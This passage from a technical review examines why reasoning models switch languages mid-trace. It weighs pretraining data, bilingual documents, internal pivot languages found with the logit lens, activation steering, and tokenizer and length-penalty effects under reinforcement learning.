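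The researchers argue that harder problems widen the gap between reasoning in English and in Korean, so English traces receive more of the reward. This fits the pretraining account, although the harder problems may also differ in subject and notation. Fine-tuning the same model on Korean solutions to the same mixture of problems kept its traces 96.8% Korean, but it scored only 30.9% on MATH500. The drift also spread beyond mathematics. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the model trained on harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the one trained only on GSM8K.

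### What reinforcement learning amplifies

Since developers rarely publish their pretraining data, researchers usually have to guess what a model learned from it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text. They added three sets of worked problems with recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and counted how often the models used each format.

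The models quickly settled on one format and nearly stopped using the others. In a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets, TinyGSM's format became dominant within the first pass through the training problems, and accuracy rose fastest at the same time. Most of these runs used PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. GRPO produced the same tendency, but training was less stable.

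This supports the premise that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model learned in pretraining, but the format a model settled on was not always its most common or most accurate. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet it ended up using TinyGSM's. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mix. The new model started with similar shares and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1's and finished with lower accuracy than the first model.

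Model size also changed the outcome. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three sets moved toward prose, although prose was its rarest format at the start and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. If languages behave like these formats, we can't predict that a model will settle on English just because English makes up most of its corpus. However, Zhao and colleagues varied formats rather than languages, and they name multilingual mixtures as an open question.

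A model also may not reason best in the most common language in its pretraining data. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which language to use on a multilingual set of arithmetic problems. Averaged over the languages of the questions, its responses were more accurate in Chinese than in English. On this evidence, reinforcement learning could just as well move a Qwen model toward Chinese, yet QwQ-32B-Preview mostly switches in the opposite direction. The two models differ in size and training, so the conflict is not decisive.

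Dobler and colleagues trained models with a reward for reasoning either in English or in the prompt's language, and found a modest advantage for English. On languages seen in training, the advantage averaged 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. It was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German, as expected under the pretraining account if the first three are scarcer in the training text.

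Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, question how widely the amplification premise holds. They found that traces drift away from normal human language when a model trains on tasks whose solution reinforcement learning cannot draw out of the base model. Separate runs with the same starting model and data also produced different linguistic patterns, so the base model did not determine the result. But they doubt that language mixing is drift in their sense, because bilingual people switch languages too.

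### Documents that contain two languages

Pretraining could also cause mixing without making any language better for reasoning. Many web pages contain more than one language, and a model trained to predict such pages learns where a second language tends to appear. On this account, a model that switches languages in a trace is continuing a pattern from its training text.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such text in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They divided the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and searched for English combined with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation.

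Little of this text was code-switching in the linguistic sense. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, only 10% showed people alternating between languages in a conversation. Another 40% contained translations or closely related content, 24% contained unrelated text on the same page, and 21% cited names or publications in their original language. The remaining 5% were detection errors. Languages with more monolingual text also had more bilingual passages (correlation 0.944), which makes the two pretraining accounts hard to separate.

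*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of educational web pages and found English in about 51% of the Chinese documents but Chinese in only 0.4% of the English ones. The English was usually a word or short phrase inside a Chinese sentence, often a proper noun such as "Microsoft". About 3% of the switched segments were whole sentences.

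A model that imitated these pages would put English into Chinese text much more often than Chinese into English text. QwQ-32B-Preview does this, and the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B already shows the same asymmetry. The form of the mixing is also consistent with imitation, at least when a Chinese sentence contains a single English term such as "undefined". It is less consistent when a trace changes to English for several lines, because whole switched sentences are rare in the Chinese pages. These collections are only a stand-in for QwQ's training data, which Alibaba has not published.

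To show that mixed-language documents cause a model to mix languages, researchers would have to remove them from the training data and see whether the model switches less. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed such documents in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, but they measured translation rather than spontaneous switching. They pretrained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on open data, half English and half French, German or Spanish. Around 2% of the text was bilingual, of which 72% was what they call code-switching, a broad category that includes foreign quotations and terms, and 14% was translated text.

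When asked to translate English into German, the model trained on the full English–German corpus wrote German in 86.6% of sampled outputs. A model trained without the bilingual documents did so in 43.6%, and most of its other outputs repeated the English. Restoring only the translated documents raised the figure to 89.7%, while restoring only the code-switched ones raised it to 45.2%.

The ability to switch out of English when asked therefore came from translations, not from pages on which people mix languages. This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which code-switched pages teach a model to code-switch, but doesn't refute it, because a model could learn to insert foreign terms without learning to translate. Removing bilingual documents barely affected performance on reasoning tasks. Shao and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning or count unrequested switches.

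Wang, Li and colleagues did find a broader effect when Chinese was scarce. They trained a model on 100 times as much English as Chinese, once with mixed documents and once with monolingual replacements. Without the mixed documents, the model's perplexity on Chinese text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 40.5 to 66.0. Its internal representations of Chinese and English sentences with the same meaning also became less similar. Mixed documents may help a model apply what it learned in one language to another, but this result doesn't show that they make it switch languages.

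### The same pretraining with different results

Models with the same pretraining can differ greatly in how much they mix languages, as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview do on Chinese problems. Pretraining therefore cannot be the complete explanation, which is consistent with the argument above because its second premise requires reinforcement learning. A difference that arises before any outside researcher applies reinforcement learning is harder to explain with this argument.

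Before training each model, Dobler and colleagues checked which languages it used. For every prompt language, the pretrained Qwen3 models used that language in at least 2.5% of their traces. After Alibaba's later training, most Qwen3 models met this low threshold only for Chinese, apart from English, though the 8-billion-parameter version also met it for German and Russian. The pretraining text enabled the models to reason in many languages, and later training largely stopped them from doing so.

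Those stages may have included English examples. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that two widely used collections, OpenThoughts3 and the first release of Nvidia's Nemotron post-training data, contain reasoning traces only in English. Fine-tuning on them could teach a model to reason in English regardless of its pretraining mix. We don't know whether this happened with Qwen3, because Alibaba has not released its post-training data. R1-Zero is a better test of the pretraining mix's effect because it had no fine-tuning examples, although its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. The language of such worked solutions could matter more than the language of the whole corpus.

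Depending on the reward, later training can also make the same model either drift from the requested language or keep to it. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) started two reinforcement learning runs from one Qwen3-4B checkpoint that had already been trained on examples in six languages. With a reward for correctness alone, adherence to the requested language fell to 8.7%. With an added language reward, it was 99.8%. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 60.5% and 60.1%, so the model could reason about as well in the requested languages when training rewarded it for using them. Another language could still have had an early advantage that started the drift in the first run and disappeared later in the second.

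Even where the pretraining account works, it explains some kinds of mixing better than others. It explains well why an OLMo 2 trace would switch entirely from Korean to English, but not why a trace would switch for one word and then return, since a model that reasons better in English should stay in English. The collapse experiments also produced these smaller switches. In one Korean solution about the profits from a lemon tree, the headings are in English ("Initial Investment", "Annual Revenue") and the sentences below them are in Korean. Documents that mix languages explain such headings more naturally than a general advantage in English reasoning does.

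English dominance in pretraining is weakest as an explanation when the trace is already in English, because it doesn't explain why the model would switch to another language. Li and colleagues tracked a small distilled model through reinforcement learning and found that mixing on English problems rose from 25% to 100%. The model's pretraining also included a lot of Chinese, which could be the source of the non-English tokens, but something in the later training must have made them more frequent.

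*Olmo 3* (2025) makes a more direct test possible. It describes a family of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model whose pretraining data are public, with the stated aim of studying how those data affect RLVR. Researchers could count how often each language appears in the data's worked solutions and mixed-language documents, then compare those counts with the languages in the models' traces at successive training steps. Pretraining two versions with different shares of languages such as Thai and Ukrainian would show whether the share itself determines which language remains in the traces.

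## An internal working language that comes to the surface

A model trained mostly on English may process other languages in a partly English form, even when it writes no English. On this account, the middle layers represent what the model is about to write in a form closer to English, or to another dominant language, than to the language of the prompt, and the last layers convert it into the prompt's language. Language mixing occurs when the conversion fails and an English word comes out instead.

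Researchers have tested the first two parts of this claim many times, usually on models that do not write reasoning traces. They call the language that the middle layers appear to use a pivot language. The third part, the one that would explain mixing, has much less evidence.

### Reading the layers with the logit lens

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023), the vector has 4,096 numbers, and each of the model's 32 layers adds another vector to it. The model multiplies the final vector h by a matrix U, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The result, z = Uh, gives each token a score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities proportional to e^z.

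The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step early. The vector has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take it after layer 20, multiply it by U and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama 2. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives the French word "fleur" and leaves its translation blank. The last layer correctly ranks 花 ("flower") first, but at several earlier layers the top token is the English word "flower", even though the prompt contains no English.

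The same thing happened across 139 Chinese words, chosen because each is a single token in both Chinese and English. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the lens produced almost random tokens up to layer 40. From layer 41 to 70, the English version of the correct word was the most probable, and the Chinese version overtook it only in the last ten layers. Results for German, French and Russian were similar.

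These exercises tested single words on an older model. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger or newer models write whole sentences, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared at an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" had all appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" had not. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared first in English was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on the most languages of the four.

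Nouns and verbs passed through English more often than grammatical words did. If these English words leaked into a trace, they would appear inside sentences that kept the prompt language's grammar. QwQ-32B-Preview's "因为除法会undefined" fits this pattern. The same model's full English clauses do not, because their articles, prepositions and word order are English too. A trace that is in English from its first word is even harder to describe as a series of failures to convert English words into the prompt language.

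### Models with other dominant languages

If the pivot comes from the training text, it should change when the text does. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with two models built for Japanese, all with 13 billion parameters. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) included Baichuan-2, whose dominant language is Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training text is fairly balanced across languages. The table combines both studies' results.

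| Model | Training text | Language processed | What the middle layers decode into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English | Japanese, Chinese or French | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2's, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | Japanese | Japanese and English |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese | Mainly Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Chinese | More Japanese than English |
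| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | French | More English than Japanese |
| Baichuan-2 | Mostly Chinese | English | Chinese |
| BLOOM | Fairly balanced | English or Chinese | No clear language |

A pivot therefore need not be English, and a model can have two. A second pivot, in Chinese, could account for the Chinese line in QwQ-32B-Preview's answer to the English problem about Drinkets. That line is one of the harder cases for this explanation, because an English pivot contains no Chinese to leak.

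But LLM-jp used whichever pivot language was closer to the language it was writing, and a model that followed this pattern should use English as its pivot when writing an English trace. The pattern also doesn't explain why Lin and Jurgens often found mainly Chinese traces for prompts in unrelated languages such as Arabic.

### English, or a form that belongs to no language

Because the lens can only output tokens, it would return a word even for a vector that represented the idea of a flower in no particular language. In a model trained mostly on English, that word might well be "flower".

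A toy model with two numbers per vector shows how this could happen. The first number measures how strongly the vector expresses "flower", and the second measures language, with English positive and Chinese negative. Suppose the row of U for the English word is (1.2, 1) and the row for 花 is (1, −1). The English word has a slightly stronger link to the concept because it appeared more often in the training data. The table shows what the lens returns for a vector whose first number is 5, as the second number changes.

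| Language number | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Chance of "flower" over 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 73% |
| −0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| −3 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.7% |
| −4 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.09% |

In the first row, the vector has no language, yet the lens returns English. Wendler and colleagues give a similar interpretation of Llama 2, in which the middle layers work with concepts that are biased toward English, so English is a pivot for meaning rather than for words. They also found that the middle-layer vectors point mostly in directions that have little effect on the token scores, so the lens cannot show what those directions contain.

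In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and from layer 17 it produced "libro", the Italian for "book". The model had determined the output language before the concept, and the two could vary separately.

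Dumas and colleagues also averaged the vectors for one concept across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. Translation improved in all the models they tested, including Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23. They take this as evidence for concepts that belong to no language, since averaging five language-specific forms should have produced a muddle. The result counts against a separate inner form for each language, but an English pivot would produce the same result. If all five words become something like English by the middle layers, their average is also something like English.

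A model can develop an internal form shared across languages without being trained on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and broke their activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognizable kind of input. Most features in the early and late layers responded to particular languages, while most in the middle layers responded to several. The same was true of a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. English still had some influence when it was present, because features specific to other languages overlapped more with English ones as the share of English in the training text grew.

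BLOOM provides similar evidence. Its middle layers had no clear pivot, but sentences and their translations still had similar vectors there. Wu, Yu and colleagues report that after a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers lean toward the English word "and". The vector plausibly means something like "another item follows", and "and" is the nearest word. It seems unlikely that the model is translating the code into English and back.

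Some of the evidence for a more thoroughly English working language comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's layers to change what it writes. Schut and colleagues steered models toward topics such as animals and found that vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If the model worked in a language-neutral space, the source language should make little difference. But when Wu, Yu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, vectors from "good" and "bad" worked about as well as vectors from their Spanish and Chinese equivalents. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not settle the question.

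In a small test by Zhong and colleagues, the pivot language seemed to affect content as well as wording. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month the Japanese school year starts. Intermediate layers leaned toward answers that fit the culture of the pivot language, and later layers corrected them.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) supports a position between the two readings. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. Of 27 features in the parts of the mechanism that the languages appeared to share, 20 were active for all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, although they had to apply the new features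 at six times their normal strength.

However, the researchers describe English as the default output. The shared features for "large" were often linked more directly to the English word, while the French and Chinese words depended more on additional features for writing that word in that language.

The study also measured how many features a text and its translation share, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. Jermyn and Gurnee later found in *Features & In-context learning* that this overlap grows with the length of the text, possibly because of spurious activations, so the measure should be interpreted with some caution.

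If English is the default, it could leak into the output without the model having worked anything out in English. A weak signal for the prompt's language would be enough, as in the toy table, where "flower" wins whenever the language number is above −0.5. Either explanation fits the fact that QwQ-32B-Preview mixes languages far more often on Chinese problems than on English ones.

### From the hidden layers to the reasoning trace

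Wang and colleagues most directly connected a pivot to language mixing in reasoning models. They applied the logit lens to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 while the models solved knights-and-knaves puzzles, and recorded the script of the top token at each layer. For Hindi puzzles in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Latin script dominated the hidden layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, the Latin share rose in the hidden layers and in the written traces.

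The researchers then correlated the two shares across the difficulty levels:

| Prompt language | Script | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Latin | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | Latin | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

They conclude that mixing reflects the models' internal processing, and that a preference for the Latin script explains why the models drift into it. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look.

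Each correlation is calculated from only seven points, one for each difficulty level. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation, 0.72, runs from about −0.08 to 0.95, so it is compatible with no relationship. For a correlation of 0.92, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.99.

The shares of Latin script in the hidden layers and in the traces also both rise with difficulty. Any two quantities that climb steadily over seven levels will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. Trace length, for example, would probably correlate with the share in the hidden layers too. The link would be much more convincing if, among puzzles of equal difficulty, those with more Latin script in the hidden layers also had more of it in their traces.

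Even if English in the hidden layers is linked to English in the trace, the written English could be the cause. Once a trace contains some English, English tokens become more likely to follow, and the hidden layers at those positions will prepare them. A model that had learned to write English on hard puzzles because it solves more of them that way would show the same pattern. This is plausible, since forcing these models to reason in Latin script made them more accurate on Hindi and Arabic puzzles.

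The dominance of Latin script in the hidden layers also doesn't necessarily indicate an internal working language. In Llama 2, the lens returned nearly random tokens for the first half of the layers. If the same is true of the distilled models, much of the Latin script in their early layers may reflect a vocabulary made up largely of Latin-script tokens.

### Why similar models leak at different rates

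Instruct models, which developers fine-tune to follow requests but not to write long reasoning traces, seem to pivot through English in much the same way, yet they rarely mix languages. More than half of the Mandarin words that Llama 3.1 70B wrote had first passed through English, so the last layers evidently convert to the output language very reliably. An inner preference for English may be necessary for leakage, but it is far from sufficient.

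Wang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model DeepSeek started from. On the puzzles, language entropy rose from 0.08 in the instruct model to 0.51 in the distilled one with Arabic prompts, and from 0.12 to 0.43 with French prompts. The two models share the same architecture and pretraining, so the pivot cannot explain the difference unless distillation also strengthened it.

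The leakage account could still be right if training on reasoning made the final conversion even slightly less reliable. In the toy table, weakening the language number from −4 to −3 makes the English word about seven times as likely. Li and colleagues found a roughly sevenfold difference in how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on Chinese problems.

In this version of the explanation, the pivot determines which language appears in the output, and later training determines how often it appears. The toy numbers show only that this is possible. Wang and colleagues calculated their correlations only for the distilled models, and they say they did not trace the preference to any stage of training. Comparing lens readings from one model before and after reinforcement learning, at matching points in a Chinese trace, would show whether the last layers had become worse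 at suppressing English.

### Changing the output language from inside

Changing a model's language features can change the language it writes in, as we would expect if those features control it. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study, replacing the features that register the language of the prompt made Claude 3.5 Haiku give the same answer in a different language. Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features in the last layers of their models and added another's. This moved the equivalent word in the new language sharply up the models' ranking of possible next words, though getting it to the top usually took further adjustments.

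Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, 2025) used the same idea to reduce mixing. They ran translated sentences through two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found the direction along which the vectors varied most. Because the sentences had the same meaning, that direction mainly separated the languages. They then adjusted each vector along that direction in the last two layers.

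To test the method, they gave Llama 3.2 1B English passages whose second half they had translated into another language, and let the model continue. For English and Chinese, steering lowered an index of code-switching from 0.64 to 0.03, close to the 0.02 for purely English passages. Across four language pairs, the index fell by 63% to 99%. The right steering strength was hard to find, and a small change could make the model repeat itself endlessly.

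This setup differs from language mixing in a reasoning trace because the researchers created the switches themselves and neither model was a reasoning model. They also steered only toward English, which a model with an English pivot should return to most easily. Keeping English out of a Chinese trace would be a more relevant test, and a harder one if the leakage account is right.

Two other papers study switches that models make on their own. *SASFT* (2025) identifies features specific to a language and lowers their activity while the model writes, which reduces unexpected switches into that language. This works well only with large reductions, so the researchers developed a fine-tuning method that penalizes the model whenever the unwanted language's features rise above a threshold. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses the same approach and notes that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to match a target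 response but gives no explicit signal against switching.

Successful steering does not show that switches originate in an internal working language. The last layers are involved in producing every English token, whatever made it likely, so suppressing English features there would also suppress switches that a model had learned from bilingual examples or from rewards. Lin and Jurgens (2026) still describe the mechanisms as poorly understood.

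In *SASFT*, strengthening the features of the original language reduced switching less than weakening those of the unwanted one. If models switched only because the signal for the original language was too weak, strengthening it should have worked about as well. The features of the unwanted language themselves seem to be too active when a model switches, and an English default alone does not explain what activates them.

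## Shorter encodings in some scripts

The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. If training favors short traces, a model could learn to switch to whichever language needs fewer tokens for the same content. This can explain language mixing only if switching saves tokens and the training objective rewards using fewer of them.

### Why token counts differ between languages

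Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighboring pieces in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, "th" and "e" follow, and common English words soon become single tokens. Hindi words stay split unless the sample contains enough Hindi for their pairs to be among the most frequent. They also need more merges to become single tokens because they start as more bytes. "Hello" is 5 bytes and 你好 is 6, but नमस्ते is 18.

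OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages under GPT-4o's tokenizer and an older one. The table shows four of the languages.

| Language | Older tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

*Linguistic Price Tags* identifies the newer tokenizer as o200k_base, which *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) still used to count tokens for GPT-5.4. With this tokenizer, the greeting takes the same number of tokens in Chinese as in English and 29% more in Hindi. With the older one, Hindi took more than three times as many tokens as English. The text was the same both times, so the difference comes from the vocabulary, not from the script alone.

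Tokenizer fertility is usually the average number of tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) reports 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so Gubler counts characters instead and reports 0.67 tokens per character with the tokenizer of the Chinese model Kimi K2. This per-character figure can't be compared with the per-word figures.

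A fair comparison of token counts needs the same content in both languages. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and divides a translation's token count by that of the English text to get the token premium. A premium of 2 means the translation takes twice as many tokens as the English. Two Brazilian Portuguese translations had premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer, which suggests that wording alone can change the premium by several percent.

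Some premiums are far larger than that. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that token counts varied by a factor of 2 to 15 across languages, and Ahia and colleagues found a tenfold range in what users pay for equivalent content. Large gaps remain with o200k_base, for which *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports premiums from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African language with its own script.

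### Dense scripts, short terms and short solutions

The claim that Chinese is shorter can mean that Chinese script packs more content into each token, that a particular term takes fewer tokens in Chinese, or that models write shorter solutions in Chinese. A denser script would favor switching the whole trace to Chinese, while a shorter term would favor borrowing only that word. Solutions may be shorter because the model does less reasoning, which has nothing to do with encoding.

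In *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) test a popular claim that Chinese prompts cut token use by up to 40%. They cite informal counts for GPT-4o's tokenizer of about 1.33 characters per token in Chinese and 4.75 in English, so Chinese reduces the token count much less than the character count. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgments, eight models' Chinese outputs had about a quarter as many characters as their English ones. At the rates above, an English trace of 4,750 characters takes 1,000 tokens, and a Chinese trace a quarter as long takes about 890, or 11% fewer. This is a rough estimate, since the rates and the lengths come from different models.

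### Where training could reward brevity

A reward based only on correctness is the same for a correct trace of 2,000 tokens as for one of 20,000. R1-Zero's reward had no length term, and its traces grew longer throughout training, so a general pressure to be brief probably didn't cause its language mixing. But developers cap the length of traces, and a trace that reaches the cap before giving an answer usually gets no reward.

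Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and a model writes 16 traces for one problem. Eight are in English, and eight mix languages and use 20% fewer tokens for the same reasoning. Every trace would be correct if it could finish.

| Traces | Tokens needed to finish | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,000; 6,000; 7,000; 8,500; 9,000; 9,500; 11,000; 13,000 | 3 of 8 |
| Mixed | 3,200; 4,800; 5,600; 6,800; 7,200; 7,600; 8,800; 10,400 | 6 of 8 |

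Nine of the sixteen traces earn a reward, so the mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation about 0.496. The average advantage is (0.75 − 0.5625)/0.496, or +0.38, for the mixed traces and −0.38 for the English ones. The update favors mixing even though the reward measures only correctness. With a cap of 16,000 tokens, all sixteen traces would finish and every advantage would be zero, so the update would not favor mixing for the tokens it saves.

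If switching languages shortens a trace by a fraction s, the switch makes the difference in fitting under a cap of L tokens only for traces that would otherwise need between L and L/(1 − s) tokens. With a 20% reduction and a cap of 8,000 tokens, these are traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens.

R1-Zero's cap on response length probably cut off some good traces. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that response length and accuracy both jumped after DeepSeek raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. If the lower cap was encouraging language mixing, mixing should have become less common after that step, or at least stopped rising.

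However, the mixing seen in QwQ-32B-Preview saves very few tokens. On Chinese problems, 4.28% of the model's tokens were not Chinese. Even if each of those replaced two Chinese tokens, the trace would be only about 4% shorter than a purely Chinese version. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, mixing would make a trace fit only if the purely Chinese version were over the cap but no longer than about 34,200 tokens. The model's traces on these problems averaged about 2,100 tokens.

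Some developers also remove the incentive. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes skipping traces longer than 24,000 tokens in one stage of training, instead of giving them a reward of zero. In the example above, this would leave nine finished traces, all correct, so neither kind would have an advantage, provided the skipped traces are also excluded from the group average.

A tight token limit can have a large effect on scores. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen3 reasoning model on traces rewritten in Classical Chinese, which is much terser than modern Chinese. With a limit of 1,024 tokens on a 588-question exam, the original model gave no answer 87.5% of the time and scored 11.4%, while the Classical Chinese version gave no answer 7.5% of the time and scored 52.9%. With a limit of 6,144 tokens, the original model scored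 higher, at 58.8% to 55.6%.

They applied these limits in testing and did not use reinforcement learning, but training with the tightest limit would heavily reward the terse traces. Yet a version trained on concise modern Chinese scored 52.2% at that limit, so nearly all the gain was available without Classical Chinese. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) similarly cut output length by more than 70% by training with truncation as the only length penalty. A model under a tight cap can save far more by leaving out repetition than by using shorter words from another language.

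### Length penalties and length-normalized losses

An explicit length penalty is a more direct incentive because it can give the shorter of two correct traces a higher reward. *Magistral* (2025), on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, describes a soft penalty for responses close to the maximum length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) mentions a length constraint in the reward that limited the model's performance.

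GRPO can greatly magnify a small length penalty because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 traces for a problem are correct, but eight lose 0.02 for length. The rewards are 1.00 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shorter traces have an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Without the division, the advantages would be only ±0.01. If the shorter traces are shorter because they mix languages, the update will strongly favor mixing.

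In Mistral's preliminary runs without language constraints, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. That would support this explanation only if similar runs without a length penalty produced less mixing. No published experiment seems to have changed only the length penalty and measured the effect on mixing.

GRPO's original objective divides by trace length, which is another possible incentive for shorter encodings. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this division favors short traces among correct ones and long traces among wrong ones. Each token in a trace of 1,600 tokens gets a 25% larger push than a token in a trace of 2,000, upward if the traces are correct and downward if they are wrong.

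These effects cancel if a compact language has no other benefit. Suppose its traces have n tokens and succeed with probability p, the same as the rest of the group, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. A correct trace has an advantage of (1 − p)/σ and a wrong one −p/σ, so the average push per token is

(1/n) × [p(1 − p)/σ − (1 − p)p/σ] = 0

A smaller n enlarges the upward and downward pushes in the same proportion, so their average stays at zero. The compact language becomes more common only if its traces also succeed more often. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the length bias in GRPO has little effect on training, because contributions from right and wrong traces generally balance.

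In experiments, the bias seems to lengthen traces, if anything. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after the reward's increase had slowed. Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions, limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. The bias may not have affected R1-Zero, since the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

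### Token counts for Chinese and English prompts

Li and colleagues suggest that models switch languages for single words and phrases partly because it is more efficient. Their example is "undefined", which takes one token in English and two in Chinese. But a model becomes more likely to use a shorter term only if training rewards using fewer tokens or the term was already common in similar sentences. One example also can't show that switches usually save tokens. To test that, researchers would have to compare the terms the model switched with those it left in Chinese.

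Their token counts for whole responses do not show a consistent saving either. The table gives the averages for QwQ-32B-Preview, with standard deviations in parentheses. Gaokao is the Chinese college entrance exam.

| Problems | Tokens, Chinese prompts | Tokens, English prompts | Accuracy, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2,093 (3,493) | 2,224 (2,610) | 90.6% / 92.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,095 (10,110) | 6,742 (3,738) | 36.7% / 53.3% |
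| Gaokao | 1,517 (1,050) | 2,474 (1,812) | 87.7% / 84.3% |

On MATH500, responses to Chinese prompts were 131 tokens shorter on average. That difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 195 tokens if the two sets of responses are independent. The differences were larger on the other two problem sets. Responses to Chinese prompts were 65% longer on AIME, where the model was less accurate in Chinese, and 39% shorter on the Gaokao problems, where it was more accurate. Length may therefore depend more on how well the model handles the problems than on how the tokenizer encodes each language.

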